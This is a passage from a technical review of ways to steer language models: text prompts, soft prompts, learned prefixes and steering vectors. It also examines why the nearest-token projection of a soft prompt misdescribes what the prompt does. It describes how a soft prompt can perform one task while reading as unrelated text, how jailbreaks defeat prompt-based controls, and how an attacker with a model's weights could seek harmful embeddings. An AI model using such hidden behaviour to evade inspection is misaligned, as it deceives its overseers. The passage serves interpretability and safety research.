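| Varying strength at every layer | – | 0.87 | 1.12 | – |

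Training has the largest effect on how well steering vectors score. Vectors computed as a difference of average activations score only 20% to 40% as high as trained ones. The best trained methods now score slightly above text prompts, but on Gemma 2 9B they did so only by steering at every layer, and no single-layer vector scored close to text prompts. The lead over text prompts is largest on the smallest model, perhaps because that model is worse at following instructions.

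Newer results are mixed. *MetaSteer* (2026), whose interventions depend on the context, reports higher AxBench scores than text prompts. However, AxBench tests whether a method can insert an unrelated topic into every answer, which is probably close to the best case for a vector that always pushes in one direction. In *RealControlBench* (2026), which also covers tool use, reasoning and safety, text prompts followed instructions better than every steering method on all three models tested.

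Steering also tends to get more tuning than prompting. Bao (2026) says in *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner* that the usual AxBench procedure samples ten answers at each of 14 steering strengths, or 140 answers per concept, and keeps the best strength. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) likewise picks a strength for each concept but reports a plain average for prompts, because prompts have no strength setting. A developer could also try 14 wordings of a prompt and keep the best one.

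### Strength that varies from token to token

*Steer Like the LLM*, by Heyman and Vandeputte, starts by measuring how a text prompt affects each token. Suppose a model has written an answer after being instructed to flatter the user. The researchers run the model over that answer with and without the instruction in the context, then subtract the residual streams. The difference at each token is the instruction's effect there. In Llama 3.2 3B, such an instruction had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others, a pattern that a constant steering vector cannot reproduce.

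Their replacement keeps a single direction $z$ in each steered layer but computes the strength from the token's own residual stream $x_i$:

$$x_i\leftarrow x_i+\alpha\,s(x_i)\,z,\qquad s(x_i)=\max(0,\;w\cdot x_i+b).$$

Training finds $z$, $w$ and $b$, while $\alpha$ remains adjustable and scales the overall effect. If $w\cdot x_i+b$ is 3 at one token and −1 at the next, the software adds $3\alpha z$ to the first and nothing to the second. This resembles attention to a prompt, where a token's query determines how much it draws from the prompt.

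The main training loss is the squared difference between the model's activations with steering and its activations with the instruction, summed over the steered layer and all later ones. A variant instead maximises the likelihood of the answer the model gave with the instruction. Before training, judge models remove answers that are incoherent or lack the trait, so the method learns only from cases where the instruction worked and can end up more effective than the instruction.

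In one test, Heyman and Vandeputte used three personas: evil, sycophantic and prone to making things up. Stronger steering usually makes text less coherent, so they adjusted $\alpha$ until each method's answers were as coherent as those under a text prompt. They then compared how strongly the answers showed the trait, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Control | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
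|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 29 | 30 | 35 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57 | 50 | 49 |
| Varying strength, one layer | 67 | 75 | 61 |
| Trained constant vectors, every layer | 96 | 91 | 84 |
| Varying strength, every layer | 93 | 96 | 84 |
| Text prompt | 92 | 96 | 72 |

Varying the steering strength helped a lot when the method could use only one layer, but constant vectors did about as well once it could use every layer. In the paper's measurements, constant vectors at every layer still produced activations fairly close to the prompted ones, which suggests that the model moves the effect to the right tokens in later layers. Keeping the strength constant is therefore less of a disadvantage than the single-layer comparison implies, at least for personas.

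Format requirements, such as using a set number of sections, were harder. A text prompt succeeded 72% of the time on average over four models, compared with 68% for steering with varying strength at every layer, 62% for varying strength at one layer and 14% for a constant vector at one layer. The constant vector may have scored low because its strength was left at 1 rather than tuned. Five of the twelve instruction types also take an argument, such as the number of sections, which a single vector per type cannot specify.

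In most settings, imitating the prompted activations worked worse on this test than maximising the likelihood of the answer. For several instruction types, the squared-error loss barely fell during training. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that a single direction per layer cannot reproduce the prompt's effect in those cases. Combining a text prompt with a varying vector at one layer gave the best result, 88%, but coherence fell from 87 to 84 out of 100.

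### Shared shifts and input-dependent changes

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, asked what kind of transformation a text prompt applies to a model's representations. In one experiment, they gave a language model 1,920 short stories, each once with a question about its topic and once with a question about its emotion. They recorded the hidden state at the last input token each time, then looked for a single rule that turns the topic state $h_A$ into the emotion state $h_B$ for stories not used to fit the rule.

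The simplest rule adds the same vector to every story, as a constant steering vector does:

$$h_B\approx h_A+b.$$

This moves all the stories together and leaves the distances between them unchanged. If a joyful story about a career starts out far from a joyful story about travel, it stays far away, even though the new question calls for putting them together. More flexible rules first allow rotation and stretching, and then a general affine map,

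$$h_B\approx b+(h_A-a)M,$$

where the matrix $M$ can mix all the dimensions. With this rule the change depends on the story, though the rule itself is the same for every story.

Across three language models, three vision-language models and six datasets, the shared shift explained the largest part of the change in activations, but the affine map was the simplest one that nearly reproduced how inputs are grouped under the new prompt. To test the effect on behaviour, Cheng and Kriegeskorte replaced the hidden state at one layer with its transformed version and let the model continue. The shift alone pushed many answers towards the new task, and each more flexible map brought accuracy closer to what the model achieves with the new prompt's own hidden state. Replacing the affine map with a small neural network added little.

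A shift can thus account for most of the measured change but miss the part that sorts inputs correctly. That part may hardly matter for a cheerful tone, which is the same whatever the question, but it may matter a great deal for a refusal policy, which has to separate a nerve agent recipe from chemistry homework. The experiments used short written instructions, not soft prompts or worked examples.

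Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, made a similar split for trained adaptations. They took the change that an adaptation makes to the hidden state for input $x$ and divided it into its average over all inputs and the remainder:

$$h_{\text{adapted}}(x)-h_{\text{base}}(x)=\bar F+\tilde F(x).$$

With LoRA, the shared part $\bar F$ accounted for 83% of the squared size of the change on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, averaged over 18 models. When what the LoRA matrices themselves add was split in the same way, keeping only the shared part preserved 85% of the gain in accuracy, but removing it still left 61%, so the two parts overlap in what they contribute. Training a constant vector for each layer directly gave an average accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the unadapted models.

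For text prompts with worked examples, the shared part preserved less of the gain than it did for LoRA, and it pointed in a nearly unrelated direction. The model seems to reach similar behaviour in a way that depends more on the input. A soft prompt is trained similarly to LoRA but acts through attention, as a text prompt does. Neither study tested soft prompts. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that averaging their mathematics soft prompt's contribution at one layer removed most of the benefit. However, they averaged over the tokens of an answer, while Gröger and colleagues averaged over different inputs, so the percentages are not comparable.

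### Examples as evidence and steering as a prior

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) models the output directly instead of the geometry. It treats a language model as a Bayesian reasoner that is unsure which persona to adopt. Examples in the context are treated as evidence for a persona, while a steering vector changes the prior, meaning how plausible the persona was before any examples.

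Their text prompts consist of up to 128 questions, each already answered as the persona would answer it. The questions ask whether a given statement is something the model would say. The main test used Llama 3.1 8B and five personas that its training discourages, such as a psychopath and a narcissist. If $P$ is the probability that the model's next answer fits the persona, the theory gives

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=b+a\,m+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

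Here $b$ is the starting belief, $m$ the strength of the steering vector and $N$ the number of examples. The exponent makes later examples count for less than earlier ones. Fitting the formula to the model's answers sets the four constants $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$.

Suppose $b=-6$, $a=2$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$. Without steering, 16 examples give $-6+4=-2$, a probability of 0.12. Steering at strength 1 raises it to 0.5, and strength 2 raises it to 0.88. The number of examples at which the persona takes over is

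$$N^{*}=\left(-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

which is 36 without steering, 16 at strength 1 and 64 at strength −1.

The theory correctly predicted that the probability would follow one S-shaped curve as examples accumulate and another as steering gets stronger, and that the two effects would add up inside the logarithm. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, predicted and observed probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. The correlation for the takeover points was 0.97. The S-shaped curve for examples matters for safety because a model may seem unaffected by a long run of harmful examples and then change abruptly after a few more.

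The high correlations are somewhat less impressive than they look, because four constants can fit many smooth S-shaped curves, and predicting a strength that lies between fitted ones is much easier than predicting a new persona. The pattern holds only for moderate steering strengths, between about −3 and 3 for three of the personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. On one small model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

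In the formula, steering changes the prior by adding the same amount however many examples are present, while each further example adds less. With the constants above, the first 16 examples add 4 and the next 16 add 1.7. A steering vector is therefore not equivalent to a fixed number of extra examples. It is unclear whether a soft prompt would behave more like a steering vector or like extra examples, since it contains no countable examples. Researchers could test this by training a soft prompt for a persona, adding real examples after it and measuring whether its contribution stays constant as the number of examples grows.

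### Steering only the prompt tokens

A steering vector added at every token keeps interfering with the text as the model writes it. In an example from Bao and colleagues, a vector for references to video made a model describe a printed book as containing videos. Their method instead adds the vector at one layer, only to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt.

This also required a change in training. A vector trained with its strength fixed at 1 scored 0.07 on Gemma 2 2B in AxBench and 0.02 on the 9B model. Bao and colleagues train the strength and direction together. They derive that the learning rate for the strength should grow with $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the model's width, while the rate for the direction should shrink as $n$ grows. With joint training, even the ordinary vector applied at every token reached 0.74 on the 2B model and 0.82 on the 9B model, without a search for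 the best strength afterwards.

To measure the loss of capability, they ran shortened versions of MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics) with 50 concepts. Each cell gives the MMLU accuracy, then the GSM8K accuracy.

| Control | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% / 79% | 74% / 93% | 74% / 97% |
| Text prompt | 54% / 61% | 62% / 89% | 64% / 93% |
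| Trained vector, every token | 38% / 6% | 41% / 4% | 39% / 7% |
| Trained vector, four prompt tokens | 51% / 50% | 56% / 67% | 59% / 79% |

Applying steering vectors to every token nearly destroyed the models' ability to do mathematics, although the same vectors scored well on AxBench. Restricting the vectors to four tokens recovered most of the loss, which agrees with Zhu and Zhu's results from steering one or five tokens. Text prompts reduced mathematical ability the least. They also controlled the output best on the mathematics problems, whose prompts are around 1,000 tokens long. Text prompts scored 1.03, 1.33 and 1.47 for steering on the three models on these problems, compared with 0.39, 0.58 and 1.08 for vectors applied to four tokens.

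Text prompts held up worst when the user's request also told the model to avoid the concept. Steering vectors held up better, and vectors applied at every token held up best. Wu and colleagues found a similar advantage when the goal was to suppress a concept, as their vectors kept working under jailbreaks that defeated text prompts. A developer who uses steering for safety therefore has to weigh resistance to users' instructions against damage to the model's other abilities.

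### Why prefix tuning is missing from the baselines

Bao and colleagues compared their vectors with text prompts, LoReFT (a trained low-rank edit of hidden states) and other steering vectors, but not with learned prefixes or soft prompts. They acknowledge that prefix tuning is closely related to their method and give several reasons for leaving it out.

They argue that a prefix works by reweighting attention, and that changing attention outputs is generally less effective than changing the residual stream. That may be true of a change to one layer, but a learned prefix acts in every layer, and each layer adds its attention output to the residual stream. Including a learned prefix as a baseline would have tested the claim.

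They also expect a prefix to harm general ability because it reduces the weight of the original attention output, which the formula multiplies by $1-\lambda$. But a text prompt takes attention from the rest of the context in the same way, and in their own results text prompts preserved ability better than any vector. Bao's post adds that a prefix expands the context instead of editing representations in place, which is also true of the text prompts they included.

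The tested method most similar to a trained prefix was cache steering, which shifts the stored keys and values of the prompt. It scored 0.18 on a small set of concepts with Qwen2.5 32B, while a trained steering vector scored 0.92 on the larger AxBench set. But cache steering computes its shift as a difference of averages, with no training, and the test used settings from other models without tuning them. Untrained steering vectors also do badly on AxBench, so this result is weak evidence of how a trained prefix would perform.

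The omission is unfortunate because their vector partly acts as a learned prefix. Every chat prompt begins with the same two marker tokens, so their keys and values are the same in every conversation. Once steered, these tokens give later tokens fixed, trained cache entries to attend to, as a learned prefix does. Unlike a learned prefix's entries, these replace existing ones and all derive from a single vector.

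Prefixes may not do very well on AxBench, because it provides only 72 training examples per concept and prefixes are sensitive to their training setup. Soft prompts might be a stronger baseline. Radevski and colleagues found that trained steering tokens met format requirements that averaged steering vectors almost never met, but those vectors were untrained. A fairer experiment would train a four-vector soft prompt and a four-token steering vector on the same pairs with the same objective.

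### Practical differences

The amount of computation needed is rarely a reason to choose one method over another. For a 7-billion-parameter model with about 150 tokens of context, Bao and colleagues estimate that a 100-token prompt adds 0.4% to the computation for each generated token. A steering vector adds about 0.00003%, or nothing if it acts only on prompt tokens. A soft prompt of 100 vectors takes up as many positions as the text prompt, so it adds the same amount of computation.

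Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, argues that the overhead of a prompt becomes negligible in long contexts and puts it at 0.016% for 100 tokens in a context of 16,384. His formula counts keys and values as though each layer had one small attention head. Bao and colleagues' formula gives about 0.25%, which is still small. Processing the prompt before the answer begins adds a larger overhead when the question is short, but a server can do that once and store the result.

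All of these controls are easy to remove between conversations. Removing one cleanly in the middle of a conversation requires processing the earlier text again, because the cache still holds keys and values that the model computed under the control's influence. Ostermann and colleagues rate combining controls as commonly demonstrated for text prompts and soft prompts, and describe the evidence for combining steering vectors as mixed.

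| | Text prompt | Soft prompt | Learned prefix | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to make it | Text input | Weights and gradients | Weights and gradients | Activations, and gradients if trained |
| Access to use it | Text input | Input embeddings | Key-value cache | Residual stream |
| Adjustable strength | By rewording | None built in | Only in gated variants | Yes, a coefficient |
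| Extra computation per generated token | 0.4% per 100 tokens | 0.4% per 100 vectors | 0.4% per 100 positions | 0.00003%, or none on prompt tokens only |
| Removal | Delete the text | Leave out the vectors | Delete the cache entries | Stop adding the vector |
| Combination | List the instructions | Concatenate, sometimes with a trained "and" | Concatenate prefixes trained together | Add the vectors, with mixed results |

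## Why the nearest tokens misdescribe a soft prompt

A soft prompt is a table of numbers, so a developer can't read it like a text prompt to check what it will make a model do. The usual way to translate it into text is nearest-token projection, which replaces each vector with the vocabulary token whose embedding is closest. A prompt of 20 vectors becomes a readable string of 20 tokens.

Lester and colleagues looked up the tokens nearest to each vector in the soft prompts they had trained for T5. The five nearest tokens often had similar meanings, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", unlike the tokens nearest to random vectors. Prompts trained on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, often had "science", "technology" and "engineering" among their nearest tokens, and about a fifth of the BoolQ questions concern nature or science. But the tokens made little sense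 when read in order. Lester and colleagues suggested that the prompt might prepare the model for a topic, but they did not test whether the tokens had the same effect as the vectors.

### What counts as nearest

The result of a projection depends on how the developer measures closeness. Let $E_t$ be the embedding of token $t$ and $p$ a soft prompt vector. Researchers have used the dot product $p\cdot E_t$, the Euclidean distance $\lVert p-E_t\rVert$ and cosine similarity, which compares only directions. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, A with embedding (1, 0) and B with embedding (3, 3), and training has produced the vector (1.2, 0.2).

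| Measure | Token A | Token B | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product (higher is closer) | 1.2 | 4.2 | B |
| Euclidean distance (lower is closer) | 0.28 | 3.33 | A |
| Cosine (higher is closer) | 0.99 | 0.81 | A |

The vector is almost on top of A, but the dot product picks B because B's embedding is longer. Expanding the squared distance shows where the two measures part:

$$\lVert p-E_t\rVert^2=\lVert p\rVert^2-2\,p\cdot E_t+\lVert E_t\rVert^2 .$$

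The first term is the same for every token, so Euclidean distance picks the token with the highest value of $p\cdot E_t-\tfrac12\lVert E_t\rVert^2$. The dot product has no penalty for length and, in this example, misidentifies even a real token. A's own embedding scores 1 with A and 3 with B, so the projection would turn A into B. Cosine and Euclidean distance can also disagree. Cosine assigns the vector (1, 0.9) to B, which points in almost the same direction, while Euclidean distance assigns it to A.

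All three measures pick the same nearest token if every embedding has the same length, but in real models the lengths vary. Lester and colleagues used cosine similarity, while *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), the best-known test of nearest-token projection, used the dot product. The same soft prompt could therefore project to different text depending on the measure.

### Many vectors for every token

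Whatever the measure, projection discards most of what a vector contains. A whole region of vectors around each token's embedding projects to that token. Khashabi and colleagues prove this for any true distance. If the nearest other embedding is at distance $d$, every vector within $d/2$ of a token's embedding is closer to it than to any other embedding. In the example, the Euclidean distance between A and B is 3.61, so every vector within 1.80 of A projects to A. The proof does not cover the dot product, which is not a true distance.

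Replacing a soft prompt vector with its nearest token discards information. For gpt-oss-20b, the projection picks one of 201,088 tokens, which takes fewer than 18 bits to record, while the vector has 2,880 numbers, or 46,080 bits at two bytes each. Many of those bits may make no difference to the model, but some clearly do, since researchers have trained single vectors that make a frozen model recite more than a thousand tokens.

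The model computes with the prompt vector itself, not its nearest token, so two vectors with the same nearest token can produce different behaviour. For example, a model might refuse whenever the second number of a prompt vector is above 0.5. Token A is the nearest to both (1, 0.1) and (1, 0.9) by Euclidean distance, but only the second vector would make this model refuse.

Khashabi and colleagues expect real models to vary a great deal within a region because a soft prompt enters before the first layer, and a deep network can turn small input differences into large output differences. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, add that pretraining uses only the embeddings of real tokens. Nothing in pretraining forces the model to treat the vectors between them like the nearest token. Soft prompts may also lie far from real tokens. *Learning to Translate from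 Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) cites a finding by Bailey and colleagues that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language.

### Prompt waywardness

Khashabi and colleagues asked how badly a projection could mislead. Their hypothesis is that a soft prompt can do a task almost as well as possible and still project to any text one likes, including the description of a different or contradictory task. They call this prompt waywardness. For a target text $T$ of $m$ tokens, it says that some soft prompt $\tilde P$ satisfies

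$$\big|\,\ell(\tilde P)-\ell(P^{\star})\,\big|<\Delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{proj}(\tilde P)=T ,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the task's test data, $P^{\star}$ is the best soft prompt of the same length, and $\Delta$ is small. The size of $\Delta$ may depend on the model, the task and the prompt length, but not on the text.

To find such prompts, they added a penalty to the ordinary training loss for moving away from the target text:

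$$\mathcal{L}(P)=\ell(P)+\frac{\gamma}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert p_i-E_{t_i}\rVert^2 .$$

Here $t_i$ is the $i$-th token of the target text. With $\gamma=0$ this is ordinary prompt tuning, and with a very large $\gamma$ the vectors would stay at the embeddings of the target text. Most experiments used $\gamma=0.01$. If every vector is at distance 3 from its target, the penalty is 0.09, about the same as the loss from giving the correct answer a probability of 0.91. The penalty can therefore keep the vectors near the text without outweighing the task loss.

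The main experiment used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and five classification tasks. The 62 target texts were unrelated to these tasks. They were 32 instructions for other tasks, such as drawing a conclusion from two facts, and 30 random sentences from a large text collection, including a line of C++ code. For each target, the researchers also trained a free prompt of the same length with no penalty. Both prompts started from the embeddings of the target text, and each result is an average over three training runs.

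The table gives accuracy for the free prompts and for those held near an irrelevant text. Word overlap compares the projected text with the target, and 100% means the words are the same. The last two columns show the accuracy lost to the penalty, as a percentage of the free prompt's accuracy, for irrelevant texts and for true descriptions of the task.

| Task | Free prompt | Held near irrelevant text | Word overlap | Cost, irrelevant text | Cost, true description |
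|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 1.5% | 4.1% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% | 2.3% | 0.5% |

On average, the projected text overlapped with the target by 94%, which usually means one wrong word, and the prompt lost less than 2% of its accuracy. One soft prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy, although it projected word for word to the instruction about combining two facts.

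When the penalty allows some wrong words, those words can be related to the task. In prompts for grading film reviews, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep" in one target, and "terrible" also appeared in the middle of the C++ code. In a prompt for news topics, "Category" replaced a word of the instruction. Lester and colleagues similarly found that the names of the possible answers often appeared among the nearest tokens of their trained vectors, even when training had started from random numbers.

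True descriptions of the task did no better than irrelevant text. The researchers wrote five descriptions for each task and trained prompts to project to them. The penalty reduced accuracy by 1.6% on average, compared with 1.4% for irrelevant text. Average accuracy was also nearly the same, at 81.1% and 80.7% respectively. A sensible-looking projection is therefore no sign of a better prompt. The result doesn't show that GPT-2 ignores the content of instructions, because training can adjust the vectors around any text, making up for a bad starting text as well as building on a good one.

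Waywardness was easier to produce with longer prompts and larger models. With 4 vectors, the overlap stayed below 60%, probably because so few vectors cannot both do the task and stay near a chosen text. With 14 or more, the overlap was close to 100% and accuracy fell only slightly. When the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the penalty lowered accuracy by 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and by 0.2% for the largest (1.5 billion). This fits the idea that deeper networks can do more with small differences in their input, although the trend comes from one task and a range of about one percentage point.

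All of these models are tiny by current standards, and a classification prompt only has to tip the model towards one of two to six labels, whereas a persona or a refusal policy has to shape whole answers. More importantly, Khashabi and colleagues deliberately trained their prompts towards the chosen texts. Their experiment shows that misleading projections exist and are easy to create, but it leaves open whether ordinary training produces them too.

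### Projections after ordinary training

Zhang and colleagues trained soft prompts, with no penalty, to reproduce the effect of reinforcement learning. For six models, they compared each prompt vector's nearest token with the token whose embedding it had started from. The two were the same for 84% to 100% of the vectors, depending on the model. Their standard procedure starts from randomly sampled tokens, so the nearest tokens to such a prompt are mostly the random ones chosen before training.

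In five of the six models, this was true even though the vectors had moved well away from their starting tokens. The median cosine between a trained vector and its starting token was only 0.25 to 0.34. At a cosine of 0.3, 91% of the vector's squared length comes from the component at right angles to the starting token.

The geometry of high-dimensional spaces probably explains how a vector can move so far without getting closer to another token than to the one it started from. Suppose the starting embedding has length 1 and training adds a change of length 3 at right angles to it. The trained vector's cosine with the starting token is then $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32. Another token becomes the nearest only if its cosine with the trained vector is higher. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, even the best match among 150,000 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.08. Real embeddings are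 not random, and training could in principle move the vector directly towards another token, but a change in almost any other direction leaves the starting token as the nearest.

In the sixth model, gpt-oss-20b, by contrast, the vectors barely changed direction during training, with a cosine of 0.999, but their effect on the model changed greatly. On mathematics problems, the trained prompt closed 86.8% of the gap between the model's next-token predictions and those of its reinforcement-learning teacher, while the untrained prompt closed 2%. Nearly all of the trained vectors still had their starting token as the nearest token, so replacing them with their nearest tokens would nearly restore the untrained prompt and lose almost all of the effect.

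A projection can therefore fail both when the vectors move far and when they hardly move. The changes to the vectors lay in fewer directions than shuffled or random changes would, so training had given them some structure, but the nearest tokens do not reflect it.

Written instructions did not reproduce the effect either. The trained prompt mainly made the model check its results, but an instruction to do so closed only 2.1% of the gap. "It makes the model check its work" may still be a good description of the soft prompt, because a sentence can describe a behaviour correctly and yet fail to produce it when used as an instruction.

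The vision-language paper *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* includes an even simpler example without images. The researchers trained four soft prompts of ten vectors each for a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, two to make it add a list of numbers and two to make it multiply them. The lists came with no instructions, and with these prompts the model gave exactly the right answer 86% to 100% of the time. All 40 vectors had the same nearest token, a rare musical symbol, so nobody could have used the nearest tokens to tell the addition prompts from the multiplication prompts.

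These vectors were also quite close to the symbol, with cosines of about 0.8. A high cosine would not have helped a developer judge whether the projection was trustworthy here.

### Different answers to the same words

A soft prompt adds vectors to the input. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, instead changed the embeddings of the user's request to try to get a safe answer. The altered embeddings projected back to the original words in every case, but the model's answers changed.

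Their method treats each request separately. The model first answers the request as usual, and OpenAI's moderation service scores the answer between 0 and 1 for 13 kinds of harm. The highest of these scores, $\Phi(X)$, is the quantity to reduce, where $X$ stands for the request's embeddings. If it is below 0.1, the software leaves the request alone. Otherwise it makes eight copies of the embeddings, adds a different pattern of random noise $U_i$ to each, and has the model answer all eight. The scores of these answers give an estimate of the direction in which harm increases:

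$$g=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i ,$$

where $\mu$ sets the strength of the noise. The software then takes a step of fixed size $\eta$ the other way,

$$X\leftarrow X-\eta\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert},$$

and repeats the process up to ten times. Suppose the first answer scores 0.8, and two of the noisy copies score 0.9 and 0.3. The second copy gets five times the weight of the first and the opposite sign, so the step goes mostly towards the noise that made the answer safer. The method needs access to the input embeddings but not to gradients, since it only runs the model forwards.

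The table shows how many requests led to answers that the moderation service flagged as harmful. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests disguised by role-play or other framing, and HarmBench contains direct ones.

| Model | WildJailbreak (2,000), before → after | HarmBench (400), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 17 → 0 | 16 → 0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 165 → 0 | 8 → 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 218 → 0 | 17 → 0 |
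| Phi-3.5-mini | 126 → 0 | 8 → 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 278 → 59 | 42 → 14 |

Most models needed only one or two steps, but Gemma 3 needed about six and still gave some harmful answers. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that its shorter embeddings leave less room for a safe direction, or that its safety training is too limited for any nearby vector to bring out a harmless answer.

This table may somewhat overstate how well the method works as a defence. The same moderation service guides the search, decides when to stop and grades the result, so the low count is partly a product of the setup. The paper also doesn't compare the method with random steps of the same size under the same stopping rule. On Llama 3.1, using one noisy copy worked about as well as using many, so almost any small change might work if the software kept trying. Each request that enters the search takes roughly 8 to 30 seconds.

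The result about projection holds whether the steps were well aimed or partly lucky, because embeddings with the same nearest tokens led to harmful answers in one case and harmless ones in the other.

Saglam and Kalogerias explain this by the size of the regions. Around a hundred thousand embeddings lie in a space of more than a thousand dimensions, so each token has a lot of room around it. The method also spreads its step over the whole request, which averages about 142 tokens in WildJailbreak. With Llama's step size of 1.3, each embedding moves by about 0.11. These small steps are a more likely reason that the words stayed the same than the method's rule for keeping the altered embeddings in roughly their original direction, because that rule only requires a cosine of 0.2.

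They also tried the reverse, searching for nearby embeddings that would make answers more harmful, and got no meaningfully harmful answers. They attribute this to safety training, which may make aligned models refuse across a wide region of nearby embeddings. But their search can only follow differences in the harm score, so it has nothing to follow when every nearby answer scores close to zero. An attacker with the model's weights could avoid this problem by using exact gradients towards a harmful target text. The failed search is therefore weak evidence that harmful behaviour cannot be reached without changing the words.

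### A partial exception in an image model

In another experiment from the vision-language paper with the arithmetic example, however, the nearest tokens did carry some of the soft prompt's effect. The researchers trained soft prompts for finding objects in images, placing one to three vectors between the image and the query text and starting each from the embedding of a space character. After training, they replaced each vector with its nearest text token by cosine similarity and tested the model again without retraining.

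The test covered nine collections of images, including aerial photographs, sports scenes and industrial defects. The average detection score, out of 100, was 8.9 with no soft prompt, 13.1 with the trained vectors and 9.9 with their nearest tokens, so the nearest tokens kept 24% of the improvement. The detailed results in the appendix do not support the main text's claim that the substitution retained most of the adaptation. On the six collections where the tokens beat the model without a prompt, they kept about 33% of the improvement. On two others they did worse than no prompt, and on the ninth no method worked.

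Even that share is hard to interpret. The nearest tokens stayed close to those at the start of training, and the paper says that when asked what a soft prompt vector means, the model usually treats it as the space character. Part of the gain from substitution may therefore come from inserting a blank token between the image and the query, not from anything learned in training. The researchers chose the space character because it should not change the prompt's meaning, but they did not report how the model scored with an untrained space in that position. Two of the six improvements were smaller than one point, which the paper treats as a tie.

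In the same study, looking for the nearest image patches instead of the nearest words was more informative. An image patch is a small piece of a picture, which the model converts to a vector of the same width as a token embedding. In one setup, the query left out the name of the object, so the soft prompt had to stand in for it. The nearest patches then showed the object that the model was supposed to find. When the query included the name, the vectors no longer matched patches of the object.

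The closest known vectors can reveal what a soft prompt has learned if the known vectors include a match for it. The evidence for this is a set of examples, not a measured rate. The closest vectors were also poor substitutes for the learned ones. When the researchers substituted the nearest patches for vectors trained with the object names present, the average score fell to 5.3, and the model produced no usable detections on three collections.

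### When the tokens can be trusted

How much a substitution changes the model's behaviour depends on how far the nearest token is and on how sensitive the model is in that direction. Near the end of training, the loss is roughly flat around a soft prompt vector $p$, because training has removed most of the slope. Replacing $p$ with its nearest embedding $E$ then changes the loss by approximately

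$$\ell(E)-\ell(p)\approx\tfrac12\,(E-p)^{\top}H\,(E-p),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If the curvature is 200 in one direction, a token only 0.1 away in that direction raises the loss by 1. If it is 0.1 in another direction, a token 2 away raises the loss by just 0.2. The formula holds only for fairly small moves, but it shows why distance is not enough. The gpt-oss prompt's vectors still pointed almost exactly at their starting tokens and yet had a very different effect.

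Patel and colleagues propose three ways to measure whether a projection is faithful. The first compares the vectors with their nearest embeddings. The second compares the model's outputs when it is given the vectors with its outputs when it is given the nearest tokens, and the third compares its task performance in the same way. The first needs only the weights, but it can mislead for the reason given above. The other two are substitution tests, because they run the model on the tokens in place of the vectors.

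Their paper states that substitution loses all of a soft prompt's improvement, but gives no figures. Its one soft prompt experiment would also be a poor basis for testing this claim. The prompt raised a small T5 model's accuracy on BoolQ from 38% to 62%. These figures add up to 100%, so the model may have switched from always answering "no" to always answering "yes".

A useful substitution test needs to separate what training added from what was there at the start. A developer could run the frozen model on the same new inputs with the trained vectors, with their nearest tokens and with the tokens that training started from. If $A$ is the score in each case, the share of the learned effect that the tokens keep is

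$$K=\frac{A_{\text{nearest}}-A_{\text{start}}}{A_{\text{trained}}-A_{\text{start}}} .$$

$K$ is near 1 when the tokens account for most of what was learned and near 0 when they account for almost none of it. For the gpt-oss mathematics prompt, the nearest tokens were nearly all the starting tokens, so $K$ must be close to 0. For the image model, $K$ would be 24% if an untrained space had no effect, and 11% if a space alone raised the average score from 8.9 to 9.5.

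When training starts from random numbers, there are no starting tokens to compare against, so the developer can use random tokens instead. It also helps to train the prompt several times from different starting points. If the same words appear each time, and prompts for other tasks give different words, the words probably reflect the task. The answer names that Lester and colleagues found after random starts appear repeatedly across runs, while the musical symbol appears in prompts for different tasks.

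For attribute control, the score should cover more than the target behaviour. A refusal prompt and its nearest tokens might both stop the model from answering harmful requests, while only one also makes it refuse harmless ones. The developer would need to compare refusal rates on both kinds of request, and preferably next-token probabilities too, since two prompts can have the same accuracy and still fail on different inputs.

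Tokens that pass such a test may still be unreadable. Patel and colleagues used a search program to find prompts, made only of real tokens, that would get a small GPT-2 model to sort film reviews by sentiment. Projection is exact for such a prompt because every vector is already a token embedding. The best five-token prompt, which reached 81% accuracy, was "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly". When the researchers also rewarded the program for natural-sounding text, accuracy fell to 71% and the result was "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely". The words were more common but still had no visible connection to film reviews.

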